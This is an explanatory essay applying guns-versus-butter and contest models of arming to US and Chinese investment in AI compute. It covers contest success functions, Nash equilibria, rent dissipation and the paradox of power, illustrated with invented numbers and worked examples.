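# Guns-versus-butter and contest models of arming applied to national investment in AI compute

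## The question and the models

Guns-versus-butter models describe how a state divides limited resources between "butter", the goods its people consume or invest, and "guns", whatever it spends to improve its position against a rival. Contest models add a formula that turns the rivals' spending into each one's chance of winning or share of what they dispute. The two usually appear together because a state's choice of how much to spend on guns depends on what it expects to gain from them. Economists and political scientists developed these models with armies and arsenals in mind.

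The United States and China are both adding compute, the computing capacity that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The US government describes a race for "global dominance" in AI on its *AI Action Plan* page, and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap economic and security benefits. Chinese AI firms are racing to catch up with the Americans and hope to overtake them, according to CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026). If each country buys compute partly because the other does, will they buy too much, and how would anyone know?

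The research group Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. That could be a bargain or a waste, depending on what it earns and on what the buyers would have spent without a rival. The usual benchmark for "too much" is the joint optimum, the spending the rivals would choose together if they could bind themselves to it, and overinvestment is whatever they spend above that. This benchmark counts only the rivals' own gains and losses, so a level of compute could suit the United States and China together and still be wrong for everyone else. The economist Li Gan makes the same point about his model of competing AI companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where the coordinated outcome differs from the social optimum because it leaves out consumers and losses that fall on outsiders.

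Some national investment in AI compute would probably happen without a rival, and a model of rivalry can explain only the rest. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared how officials and online publics in both countries talked about R1, the model that the Chinese startup DeepSeek released in January 2025. They argue that people use talk of a race to authorize spending and restrictions, and then cite the results as proof of the race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) adds that Chinese developers, short of some inputs and steered by Beijing, are also competing along other lines.

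### The choice, and the missing court

Skaperdas (2005) sets out the basic version in *Anarchy*. Each of two countries divides its resources R, a composite of labor, capital, land and other inputs, between guns, G, and butter. In the simplest case, where a unit of resources makes a unit of butter, a country's butter is R − G. President Eisenhower illustrated the trade-off in 1953 by equating the cost of one heavy bomber with that of a modern brick school in more than thirty cities.

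If property were perfectly secure, both countries would set G at zero and consume everything they made. Without that security, each can seize or extort the other's butter, so guns protect a country's own output and give it a claim on its rival's. Guns also reduce the total amount of butter, because the resources used to make them could have made butter instead.

These results hold even if the countries never fight. In Skaperdas's model, the two countries first choose their guns, then bargain over the butter, and fight only if the bargaining fails. War is destructive and most people dislike risk, so both sides usually do better by settling. But each will insist on terms about as good as it could expect from a fight, and those depend on the guns. A country can therefore get a better settlement from arms it never uses. An advantage in AI could also improve a country's settlement without a war.

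No higher authority, with laws, courts and police, stands over states to enforce a contract keeping G at zero. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. States have to enforce their agreements themselves, ultimately by threatening force, which the contract would abolish. Skaperdas grants that norms, treaties and international law can restrain states, but he still takes the capacity for force as the main thing that gets a party better terms.

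The United States and China have made agreements about AI. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and in November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither agreement limits how much compute a country buys. Under a real cap, each side would gain by secretly exceeding it while the other complied, and the side that complied would have no court to appeal to.

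Having a court is not enough either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it contains no penalties and does not restrict the speed of development. These companies operate in a country with working courts, but the courts have no written limit to enforce.

### Nash equilibrium in one small table

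A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The table below uses invented numbers. Each state starts with resources worth 10 and decides whether to spend 3 of that on a build-up. If only one builds, it takes 5 from the other. If both build, their efforts cancel and neither takes anything. The first number in each cell is the US payoff and the second is China's.

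| | China holds | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **US builds** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If China holds, the United States gets 12 by building and 10 by holding. If China builds, the United States gets 7 by building and 5 by holding. The United States therefore builds either way, and so does China, which faces the same payoffs. Both states building, with 7 each, is the only Nash equilibrium. The joint optimum is the top-left cell, where both hold and each gets 10, but it is unstable because either state could get 12 by building alone. In equilibrium, each state gets 7 instead of 10 because it has spent 3 on building without gaining anything from it.

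*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines an economy's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. An economy that pauses alone to work on safety therefore becomes less secure, so both economies do as little safety work as they can.

The dilemma depends on the payoffs chosen, though. Suppose a build-up by either state creates a danger that costs each of them 3. Building alone is now worth 9, less than the 10 from mutual restraint, so if China holds, the United States wants to hold too. But if China builds, the United States gets 4 by building and 2 by holding, so it builds. Both holding and both building are now equilibria, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects of the other. Some writers call this a trust dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*,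 model two states that either race toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pause, and find a region like this when the states see loss of control as costly enough. They also stress that the method identifies which outcomes are stable, not which one the players will choose.

If the build-up carries no danger and instead returns 4 in ordinary economic value, more than it cost, both states still build. Each ends with 11, which beats the 10 from mutual restraint, so the joint optimum is now for both to build. An observer would see the same behavior as in the original table, with two rivals building and each citing the other as the reason, but there would be no overinvestment. The main difficulty with the question about compute is that the build-up is easy to see, while whether it is overinvestment depends on payoffs that are hard to see.

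The table gives states a yes-or-no choice, but states choose how much to buy. It also assumes that a lone builder gets 5, when that payoff should depend on how much each side spent. Contest models fix both problems by letting G be any amount and using a contest success function to convert the two amounts into each side's chance of winning or share of the prize.

### Where the models came from

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo published the first model of the choice between producing and taking that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, know of. His 1954 book was about why some regions are rich and others poor, and a University of Oslo account of his work credits it with anticipating the study of strategic behavior between countries. Other economists ignored the model. Jack Hirshleifer revived the idea from 1988 on, with models in which rivals weigh a little more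 production against a little more fighting strength. He named the link between arms and victory the "technology of conflict", and by Hirshleifer (1995), *Theorizing about conflict*, he was treating conflict as a branch of economics on a par with exchange. Skaperdas (1992), *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*, added two counterintuitive results. Parties with no property rights need not end up fighting, even if they meet only once, and the party with the more valuable resources can end up with less power, because a more productive country gives up more butter for each gun. Skaperdas later warned against taking the second result literally, since it fails in more general versions of the model. In Powell (1993), *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, the political scientist Robert Powell modeled two states that repeatedly divide their resources and decide whether to attack,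 so that restraint today can depend on what each expects tomorrow.

### Why compute fits the old categories badly

Gan defines an AI company's compute as the chips, data centers and electricity it uses. He lists its purposes as serving customers, training stronger models, and research on making models safer. All three draw on the same chips, so more of one means less of another. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, defines compute as computing capacity and also separates research, training and running finished models.

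A tank counts as guns from the day it is built, but a chip can train a commercial model today and a military one tomorrow, and an inventory of chips would not show the change. Some compute is designated for military or intelligence use. *America's AI Action Plan* calls for high-security data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies, but the rest of its list covers things like faster permits, a larger power grid and domestic chip factories, which serve civilian and military users alike.

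In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) define conflict as interaction in which parties choose costly inputs that work against one another, whereas ordinary production combines inputs cooperatively. Conflict is "pure" if the spending also brings no benefit to third parties. Arming roughly fits this definition, but a promotion contest inside a firm does not, because the losing candidates' effort still adds to what the firm produces. Compute looks more like the promotion contest. A data center that improves one country's position against the other also provides services to customers, such as answering questions and writing software, so a model that counts its whole cost as waste will overstate the loss.

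Another problem is that the basic models treat a state as a single actor that chooses G, an assumption Skaperdas says he makes for simplicity. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They buy it to make money, and they rent much of it out to AI companies and other customers. Washington can make these purchases easier or harder, but it does not choose the amount.

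The category "Chinese" in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers chips sold to companies based in China. It does not imply government ownership, and it omits smuggled chips. A company based in one country may also put its data centers in another. Any estimate of China's G therefore depends on which owners and locations it includes.

### Four quantities to fix

Two people can accept all of these models and still disagree about whether the United States and China are overinvesting, usually because they assume different values for one of four quantities.

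- The prize, P, is the value of what the winner gains over the loser. What counts is the gap between them, so P can be small even if AI matters enormously, for example if the loser can copy the winner's models within months. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts the American lead in models at six to nine months. How much a lead of that length is worth is a large part of the dispute.
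- Decisiveness, m, is how strongly a spending advantage raises the chance of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, who call it effectiveness, describe a high value as less noise in determining the winner. Wang gives the United States roughly seven times China's compute. With a high m that would nearly decide the matter, and with a low one China would keep a fair chance.
- The cost of compute is the butter a state gives up for one more unit of it. The rivals do not face the same cost. US export controls limit which chips China can buy, while *America's AI Action Plan* contrasts an American power supply that has stagnated since the 1970s with China's rapid expansion of its grid.
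- The civilian return, b, is what a unit of contest spending gives back in ordinary economic value. For a missile in a silo it is close to nothing. For a data center full of paying customers it may be most of the cost, or more than all of it, and in that last case the invented table above turned from a trap into a good investment.

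## How relative spending becomes a chance of winning

*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) compares a contest success function to a production function, except that the output is a probability and the inputs work against each other. Here the inputs are the two rivals' spending, G1 and G2, and country 1's chance of winning rises with G1 and falls with G2.

### Two formulas

The most common choice is the ratio form:

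p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m)

Here p1 is country 1's chance of winning, country 2's chance is 1 − p1, and m is decisiveness. If the United States spends 200, China spends 100 and m is 1, the United States has a 200/300, or 67%, chance of winning. Gordon Tullock used the formula in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which is spending to win favors from a government. According to *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024), his version and its generalizations are still by far the most popular for contests with a limited number of rivals.

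The main alternative is the logistic form:

p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G2 − G1)))

In the logistic form, the constant k plays a role similar to that of m, but only the gap between the two amounts matters. Suppose one country spends $2 billion and the other $1 billion, and some years later they spend $101 billion and $100 billion. With m at 1, the ratio form gives the leader a 67% chance of winning at first and 50.2% later. The logistic form gives the same chance both times, because the gap is still $1 billion. The ratio form seems more plausible for compute. A $1 billion lead would have been commanding when the whole field spent a few billion, but would make little difference now that AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year.

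Under the ratio form, a country that spends nothing is certain to lose to a rival that spends a dollar, while the logistic form leaves it some chance. According to Hwang's *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (2009), Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles under close to ideal conditions, with full information and nowhere to hide, and the logistic form suited cases where the weaker side has refuges. A country with no large data centers has a refuge of a sort, since it can still rent foreign computing or download a published model.

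Economists mostly use the ratio form anyway, partly for convenience. Many standard models with the logistic form have no pair of definite spending levels that both rivals would stick to.

### Where the formulas come from

Both formulas can be derived by assuming that each rival's performance depends on its spending and on luck, and that the rival with the better performance wins. They differ in how luck affects performance.

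The logistic form adds luck to spending, so each side's performance is G plus a random term. If that term follows the extreme value distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, the logistic formula gives exactly the chance that one side outperforms the other. Daniel McFadden proved this in 1974 while studying how people choose among options. An ordinary bell curve gives the probit form, which has almost the same shape but no simple formula.

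In the ratio form, luck multiplies spending, so performance is spending G times θ, a random number above zero. Hirshleifer and John Riley derived the case of m = 1 in 1992, and Hao Jia later extended it to any m. Jia assumes that the chance of θ falling below z is e^(−z^(−m)), up to a constant, which leads to the ratio formula.

1. Define T as θ^(−m). Under Jia's assumption, T behaves like the waiting time for an event that arrives at a constant average rate.
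2. Country 1's performance is higher, G1 × θ1 > G2 × θ2, exactly when T1/G1^m is smaller than T2/G2^m.
3. Dividing a waiting time by G^m is the same as speeding up the arrivals by a factor of G^m. The contest is now a race between two random arrivals, and the chance that country 1's comes first is its share of the combined rate, G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m).

Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe, whose work Jia and colleagues summarize, showed that a patent race can be equivalent to this contest. Each firm's spending sets its chance of making the discovery in the next moment, and the first to make it takes the prize. They also studied a tournament in which each firm pays for a number of trials and submits its best idea. Every trial is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the trials, which is the ratio form with m = 1. If doubling spending buys less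 than twice as many useful trials, perhaps because the extra trials repeat earlier ones, m is below 1.

The formulas can also be derived from axioms. Among functions in which each side's chance is its score divided by the sum of the scores, only the ratio form gives the same chances when both rivals multiply their spending by the same number, and only the logistic form does so when both add the same amount. Both forms also assume that the odds between two rivals do not depend on anyone else's spending. Jia and colleagues report evidence that this assumption fails in many real contests. It could easily fail for compute, where spending by a third country that hosts data centers for one rival may change the odds between the two.

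### Favoring one side, and allowing a draw

Equal spending gives equal chances in both formulas. When one side has a built-in advantage, as a defender often does, economists add a weight w between 0 and 1:

p1 = wG1^m / (wG1^m + (1 − w)G2^m)

When both countries spend the same amount, country 1's chance of winning is w. If w is one third and m is 1, country 1 must spend twice as much as its rival to reach an even chance. It must spend four times as much if m is 0.5, but only about 1.4 times as much if m is 2. A handicap therefore takes more spending to overcome when m is low, because spending then has less effect on the outcome.

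The weight can also depend on spending. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono 2026) models an attacker and a defender who both buy AI for cyber operations. The attacker's AI strengthens its attacks and also makes each unit of the defender's AI less effective, for example by finding ways around a detection system. In an invented example, attacks succeed 20% of the time before either side buys AI, and the defender's purchase cuts that to 11%. If the attacker then buys enough to double the strength of its attacks, success returns to 20%. If the same purchase also halves what the defender gets from its AI, success rises to 25%. No single value of m describes such a contest. Bono assumes the shapes of the curves linking spending to these effects and does not estimate them, so the model shows a possible mechanism but not how large the effect is.

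A contest may also end with no winner. One version adds a constant d to the bottom of the ratio form:

p1 = G1^m / (d + G1^m + G2^m)

Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest thinking of d as the spending of a third party, Nature, whose victory is a draw. If d and m are both 1 and each country spends 1, each wins a third of contests and the remaining third are draws. If each spends 10, draws fall to about 5%. In this version, a build-up that leaves the ratio unchanged still makes it more likely that one country wins. For AI, that would mean mutual spending brings about a decisive result that might otherwise never have happened.

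Jia derived another version, in which a rival wins only if its performance is ahead by some margin. Country 1's chance of winning is then p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + cG2^m), where c is greater than 1 and reflects the margin. With c at 2 and equal spending, a third of contests again end in a draw, but that share no longer changes as both countries spend more. Which version suits AI depends on why nobody wins. The earlier version fits better if a decisive capability is hard to reach at all, because more compute on both sides should help one of them reach it. Jia's fits better if two closely matched countries cannot dominate each other, because more compute on both sides then leaves the chance of a draw unchanged.

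### What decisiveness does to a lead

The table shows the leader's chance of winning for three sizes of lead under the plain ratio form, without a weight or draws. The lead in the last column is about the size of the American compute advantage over China that Dan Wang reported in 2026.

| Decisiveness, m | 10% lead | Two-to-one lead | Seven-to-one lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 73% |
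| 1 | 52% | 67% | 88% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 98% |
| 5 | 62% | 97% | over 99.9% |

At m = 0 each side has an even chance of winning, whatever it spends. As m grows, a smaller lead is enough to make winning likely. A 1% lead gives a 73% chance when m is 100, and more than 99.9% when m is 1,000. In the limit the higher spender always wins, however small the lead, and equal spenders have equal chances. Economists call this limit the all-pay auction, because the highest bidder gets the prize but every bidder pays. They have applied it to lobbying and patent races.

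Even if the first country to build superintelligence would win everything, the race is an all-pay auction in compute only if having slightly more compute guarantees getting there first. If luck still has a lot to do with who is first, P is very large but m is moderate.

### Estimates from battles and basketball

In 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of any of these functions. Two years later Hwang produced some from military history. For 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, with the number of troops on each side as G, the estimate of m was 0.70, with a standard error of 0.12. For 188 observations from the Second World War it was 3.42, with a standard error of 0.68. At these values, a side with a two-to-one advantage would have won about 62% of the time in the seventeenth century and 91% in the Second World War.

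The two estimates use different measures, so the higher m for the Second World War may not mean that industrial war made superiority count for more. The Second World War data give only the ratio of the two sides' "combat power", not troop numbers. Errors in measuring G usually pull the estimate of m toward zero, so if combat power captures more of what wins battles than a headcount does, it will produce a higher m even if war itself has not changed.

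Hwang also compared the two formulas by fitting a more general one, with an extra parameter that gives the logistic form at 0 and the ratio form at 1. The estimate for seventeenth-century battles was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, so the ratio form fits them much better. The ratio form still predicted only 68% of those battles correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas 2011) reviews the research on battles, which relies mostly on a dataset compiled by the historian Trevor Dupuy's institute. Military historians who knew who had won each battle rated factors such as morale and leadership, so they may have rated the winners too favorably. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued that this bias is not severe, because a severe bias would have produced much stronger correlations with victory than the data show.

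Using the same data, Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt found that numerical superiority had kept its importance since 1600. An advantage in leadership also raised an attacker's predicted chance of success by 45 percentage points, one in morale by 27 and one in intelligence by 26. They could not distinguish the effect of technology from zero. If factors other than numbers matter similarly in AI, a contest function that includes only compute will leave out a lot.

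Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because the likely outcome affects spending. An army that is clearly winning may hold back its reserves, and one that is clearly losing may give up. When Jia estimated contest functions from professional basketball, he dropped games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, since coaches then rest their best players, and games after March 31, when some teams already know where they will finish. The probit form fitted best. Elsewhere the three forms have been almost impossible to tell apart, and one survey concluded that doing so would take an unrealistic amount of data.

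AI has the same problem with cause and effect. A company with a better model attracts more customers and investors and can buy more compute, so compute leads partly result from success. Estimating m from the companies' records without accounting for this would give a value that is too high.

### From compute to a chance of winning

A more direct reason to use the ratio form for compute follows from two assumptions. This derivation does not come from any of the works cited. Let A be the capability of a country's AI.

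1. Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, A = h ln G + a constant, so the gap between two countries is A1 − A2 = h ln(G1/G2).
2. Winning is logistic in capability, p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A1 − A2))).
3. Substituting the first into the second gives p1 = 1 / (1 + (G2/G1)^(kh)) = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m), with m = kh.

The algebra relies on the logistic form becoming the ratio form when its inputs are logarithms, a fact that Jia and colleagues state in general terms. Decisiveness, m, is the product of two slopes, h and k. The slope h is how much capability a country gains from a given proportional increase in compute, and k is how much a capability lead improves the odds of winning. Either slope can be small while the other is large. For example, models might improve reliably with scale, but m could still be low if being somewhat more capable does little to help a country win the prize.

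G in this derivation measures compute, not money. If one country pays more for the same computing capacity, the price difference acts like the weight w in the version that favors one side.

The first assumption has some support from scaling laws, which link a model's performance to the resources used to train it. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces these laws from researchers at Baidu, who found that performance followed a power law in model size and training data, to OpenAI's work on Transformers, the design behind today's language models. Later work on the Chinchilla models showed how best to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. If capability is defined as the negative logarithm of a model's error, it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, as the first assumption requires, because a power law is a straight line in logarithms.

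However, error on a training objective is not the same as usefulness. Some researchers have also argued that certain abilities appear suddenly once models reach a particular scale. If so, capability would rise in steps, and a small lead in compute would matter a great deal near a step but hardly at all between steps.

### What m might be for AI

Wang's figures, a sevenfold American advantage in compute and a lead in models of six to nine months, give a rough estimate of the first slope. Sevenfold is about 2.8 doublings, so if compute were the only reason for the lead, each doubling of relative compute would add two to three months, a modest return for doubling a national investment. The estimate is crude because today's models reflect the compute that countries had when they trained them, and the ratio may have been different then.

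Better algorithms let a country get more from each chip, which multiplies its G. If both countries adopt the same improvement, it cancels out of the ratio. If only the follower has it, the ratio shifts in the follower's favor. For example, if the leader has seven times the compute but the follower gets four times as much out of each chip, the effective ratio is 1.75 to 1. With m at 1, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 64%.

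Chinese companies have built strong AI models with limited hardware. Gupta and Reddie point to Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and to DeepSeek-R1, state-of-the-art models trained with common techniques on chips that complied with US export controls.

If the follower can close a fraction f of the capability gap by imitating the leader's models, the remaining gap is (1 − f)h ln(G1/G2), and decisiveness falls from m to (1 − f)m. For example, if m is 2 and the follower closes half the gap, m falls to 1, and a leader with twice the follower's compute has a 67% chance of winning instead of 80%. A country that wants a greater advantage from its compute would therefore have a reason to protect its models as well as buy chips.

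People disagree most about the second slope, from capability to winning. Gupta and Reddie argue that for weapons it is close to flat, and they call the belief that danger rises with training compute a mirage. Their best example is Ukraine, whose military uses models with a few million parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These run on small onboard computers roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a high-end data-center chip. Gupta and Reddie also describe Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin set of images for training a system to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers, another task for a small, specialized model.

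These examples show that a country can build useful weapons without frontier compute. They are weaker evidence of what frontier compute adds, since a country with more of it can build small models too. Cyber operations look like the strongest case for an advantage from more compute. Bono argues that finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and moving through a network used to depend on scarce skill, and that attackers can now scale them up with compute. If so, m could be low for guiding drones and considerably higher for breaking into computers, and a single value of m for "the AI race" would average over contests that work differently.

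A judgment about the chance of winning implies a value of m. If differences in algorithms and prices are ignored, someone who thinks the sevenfold compute advantage gives the United States a 60% chance of winning whatever is at stake is assuming an m of about 0.2. A 75% chance implies about 0.6, a 90% chance about 1.1, and a 99% chance about 2.4.

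## How much two rivals spend, and how much they waste

The contest formula takes the two budgets as given. To predict them, economists solve for the Nash equilibrium, which depends on what the rivals are competing for.

### A fixed prize

Suppose the prize is worth P no matter how much the rivals spend to win it. Country 1's expected payoff is p1 × P − G1, since it pays for its guns whether it wins or loses. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find Country 1's best level of spending by comparing the cost of one more unit with what that unit adds to the expected prize.

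1. One more unit costs 1.
2. Under the ratio form, it raises the chance of winning by m × p1 × (1 − p1) / G1.
3. The rivals are identical, so in equilibrium both spend the same amount, G, and p1 is one half. The gain in step 2 becomes m/(4G).
4. Each country stops where P × m/(4G) = 1, which gives G = mP/4.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas write R for half the prize, so their version of the result reads mR/2.

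Together the rivals spend mP/2, so they dissipate a share m/2 of the prize. Suppose the prize is 100 and m is 1. Each country spends 25, has an even chance of winning, and expects a net gain of 50 − 25 = 25. If neither spent anything, their chances would still be even and each could expect 50. But if one country spent nothing, the other could win the whole prize by spending almost nothing, so zero spending is not an equilibrium.

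With m at 1, a country's best reply to a rival that spends G2 is √(G2 × P) − G2. In the example, the best reply to 4 is 16, and the best reply to 25 is 25. The best reply to 49 is only 21, and the best reply to 100 or more is zero. So this model does not support the common argument that a country must spend more because its rival has. Once the rival spends more than the equilibrium amount, the country should spend less, because each further unit adds too little to its chance of winning. Both sides can keep escalating only if the prize or decisiveness keeps rising, or if they think it does.

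The formula holds up to m = 2, where each country spends half the prize and expects to gain nothing. Above m = 2, spending mP/4 would lose money on average, so each country would rather drop out, and no pair of fixed amounts is stable. In the all-pay auction, where the higher spender always wins, the rivals randomize their spending and together spend the full value of the prize on average.

The prize can also be calculated from spending. If two equal rivals each spent $500 billion a year on compute purely to beat the other (an invented figure), mP would be $2 trillion a year. The prize would then be worth $2 trillion a year if m were 1, and $10 trillion a year if m were 0.2.

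### All output at stake

In the fixed-prize model, buying guns does not shrink the prize. In Hirshleifer's guns-versus-butter model it does, because the winner takes all the butter that both countries produce. Country 1's expected payoff is

p1 × (2R − G1 − G2)

A gun now has two effects. It raises the chance of winning by m/(4G), as before, but the prize is the remaining butter, 2(R − G). It also removes one unit of butter from the pool. The country would have enjoyed that unit only if it won, which happens half the time, so the gun costs it 1/2 instead of 1. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

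m/(4G) × 2(R − G) = 1/2, so G = mR/(m + 1)

and each country can expect half of the remaining butter, which is R/(m + 1).

If R is 100 and m is 1, each country spends 50 on guns and ends with 50. If both disarmed, each would have 100. The rivals arm this heavily partly because each bears only half the loss of butter from its own guns, and its rival bears the other half.

The table uses invented amounts of 100 for both the prize and each country's resources.

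| Decisiveness, m | Fixed prize: each spends | Fixed prize: dissipation | All output at stake: each spends | All output at stake: each ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 10% | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 25% | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 100% | 66.7 | 33.3 |

For AI, the fixed prize seems closer to what most people have in mind, such as a share of world markets or a military edge, with most of each economy safe whoever wins. The other model suits someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence would control everything, but they then have to explain why governments spend so little. In this model, a country that puts 2% of its resources into guns acts as if m were about 0.02, which would mean that spending barely affects who wins.

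### The paradox of power

Suppose one country has resources of 150 and the other has 100, with m still at 1 and all output at stake. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that each spends m/(m + 1) times their average resources on guns, which is 62.5. That is 42% of the richer country's resources and 62.5% of the poorer one's. The remaining butter is 125, and since their guns are equal, each can expect half of it, or 62.5, compared with the 150 and 100 they started with.

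Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. Both countries are fighting over the same pool of butter, and each gives up the same amount of butter to make a gun, so they have the same incentive to make guns, however much each put into the pool. He distinguished a strong form, in which the rivals end up equal, as they do here, from a weak form, in which the gap only narrows. For the United States and China, the paradox would mean that the poorer country devotes a larger share of its resources to compute, which can be checked against spending figures.

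One limit on the paradox is that the poorer country can run out of resources. With m at 1, it must have more than a third as much as its rival to match the rival's guns. If the richer country has 400 and the poorer one has 100, the poorer one spends everything on guns and the richer one spends about 124. The poorer country can then expect about 124 and the richer one about 153, so the gap is far smaller but has not closed. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, find a similar outcome when one side attacks and the other defends. The attacker may put all its resources into conflict, which they suggest could help explain Russia's militarized economy.

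High decisiveness also works against the poorer side, which needs more than m/(m + 2) of its rival's resources to match its rival's spending. That threshold rises with m. If the two countries have resources of 150 and 100, the poorer one can no longer keep up once m passes 4, even by spending everything it has. With m at 10, the richer country spends about 110 against the poorer one's 100 and wins about 72% of the time. On average it ends with 2.6 times as much as its rival, up from 1.5 times at the start. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008), in *The Paradox of Power*, likewise state that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

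The result also depends on how the two countries produce. In the simple model, their outputs add up. Garfinkel and Skaperdas caution that the equal outcome may not hold if each country has diminishing returns to the resources it puts into production.

A country that is worse at turning spending into victory, rather than merely poorer, may instead hold back. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, call this the discouragement effect. Weaker contestants expect to lose and try less hard, and stronger ones can then ease off too. The weighted contest formula shows a mild version of this effect. With a fixed prize of 100, m at 1, and weights of one third on country 1's spending and two thirds on its rival's, country 1 wins a third of the time. Both countries spend 22.2 instead of 25, so the lopsided contest wastes less than an even one.

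A lead can have the same effect over time. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) models rivals who fight a series of battles for one final prize. In a tug-of-war, where a player must get a set number of wins ahead, a growing lead discourages the laggard, so the rivals spend less than the prize is worth however long the contest lasts. If victory instead requires a long run of consecutive wins, a single loss wipes out the leader's progress, and the rivals can spend almost the prize's full value. Rivals in AI would therefore spend the most if the lead kept changing hands.

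Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, reaches a less hopeful conclusion for weaker parties. In his model of domestic politics, contenders build up power over generations, and in large enough societies equality breaks down and a few contenders end up with most of the power. His contest formula uses differences in power instead of ratios, so his result does not directly contradict Hirshleifer's.

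### More national AI programs

With n equal contenders for a fixed prize, each has a 1/n chance of winning, and the same steps give

G = m(n − 1)P/n²

Total spending uses up m(n − 1)/n of the prize. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, give the m = 1 case, where this share is (n − 1)/n. They find the same share in one kind of tournament in which candidates spend to prove their quality. The table again uses an invented prize of 100 and m = 1.

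| Contenders | Each spends | Dissipation | Each can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 67% | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80% | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 1 |

A third national AI program as strong as the American and Chinese ones would lead both countries to spend slightly less, which could be mistaken for restraint, but total spending would rise by a third. The United States and China would each lose more than half of their expected gain.

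Most new programs would not have this effect, because they would not be equal contenders. When two countries already spend 25 each, a newcomer's first unit of spending adds 1/50 to its chance of winning the prize of 100, a gain of 2. If it has to pay more than 2 for compute that costs the others 1, it does best to stay out. A country might still buy compute to run its own hospitals or keep its data at home, but the formula excludes that spending because it isn't used to compete for the prize. Countries can also join forces. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming groups tends to reduce total spending on conflict, even though the members of the winning group must then contest the prize among themselves.

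### Three meanings of overinvestment

So far, overinvestment has meant spending above the joint optimum. In the fixed-prize example, guns earn no civilian return, so the joint optimum is zero and all 25 that each country spends is overinvestment, even though neither has made a mistake.

Frankel and Kartik measure the waste from signaling against a world in which people could prove their quality for free, which they acknowledge is unachievable. The joint optimum is limited in the same way, because it measures what the rivalry costs but does not show that any available policy would recover the money.

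A different complaint is that a country spends more than its own return justifies. If one country spends 60 while its rival spends 25, its expected payoff is 10.6, when it could have had 25 by spending less. It would gain by cutting back no matter how much its rival spent. Such overspending cannot happen in a Nash equilibrium, so it requires either an error, such as overestimating the prize, or leaders who value winning for its own sake.

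People also say "overinvestment" when a country turns out to have spent more than it needed. The loser of a contest can always say this, since its 25 bought nothing, and the winner may learn that its rival was far behind all along. Neither discovery shows that the country spent too much given what it knew at the time. Likewise, half-empty data centers in 2030 would count against the original decision only if the buyers could have foreseen the empty space.

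A data center can pay its owner well and still push spending above the level that is best for both rivals together, if its profits come from the other rival's loss. A race that uses up most of the prize may still help everyone else. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, notes that society may welcome extra spending in research and patent races because other people benefit from the research.

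### What people do in laboratory contests

In a laboratory, researchers set the prize and the formula, so they know the equilibrium exactly, whereas nobody can observe what a government's best choice would have been. In the first experiment on this kind of contest, by Edward Millner and Michael Pratt in 1989, pairs of people bid for a prize of $8. The equilibrium bid was $2, and the average bid was significantly higher.

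Sheremeta reviewed 30 such experiments, and 28 of them found significant spending above the equilibrium. The median excess was 72%, and the excess in those 28 ranged from 10% to 256%. In several experiments, participants lost money on average.

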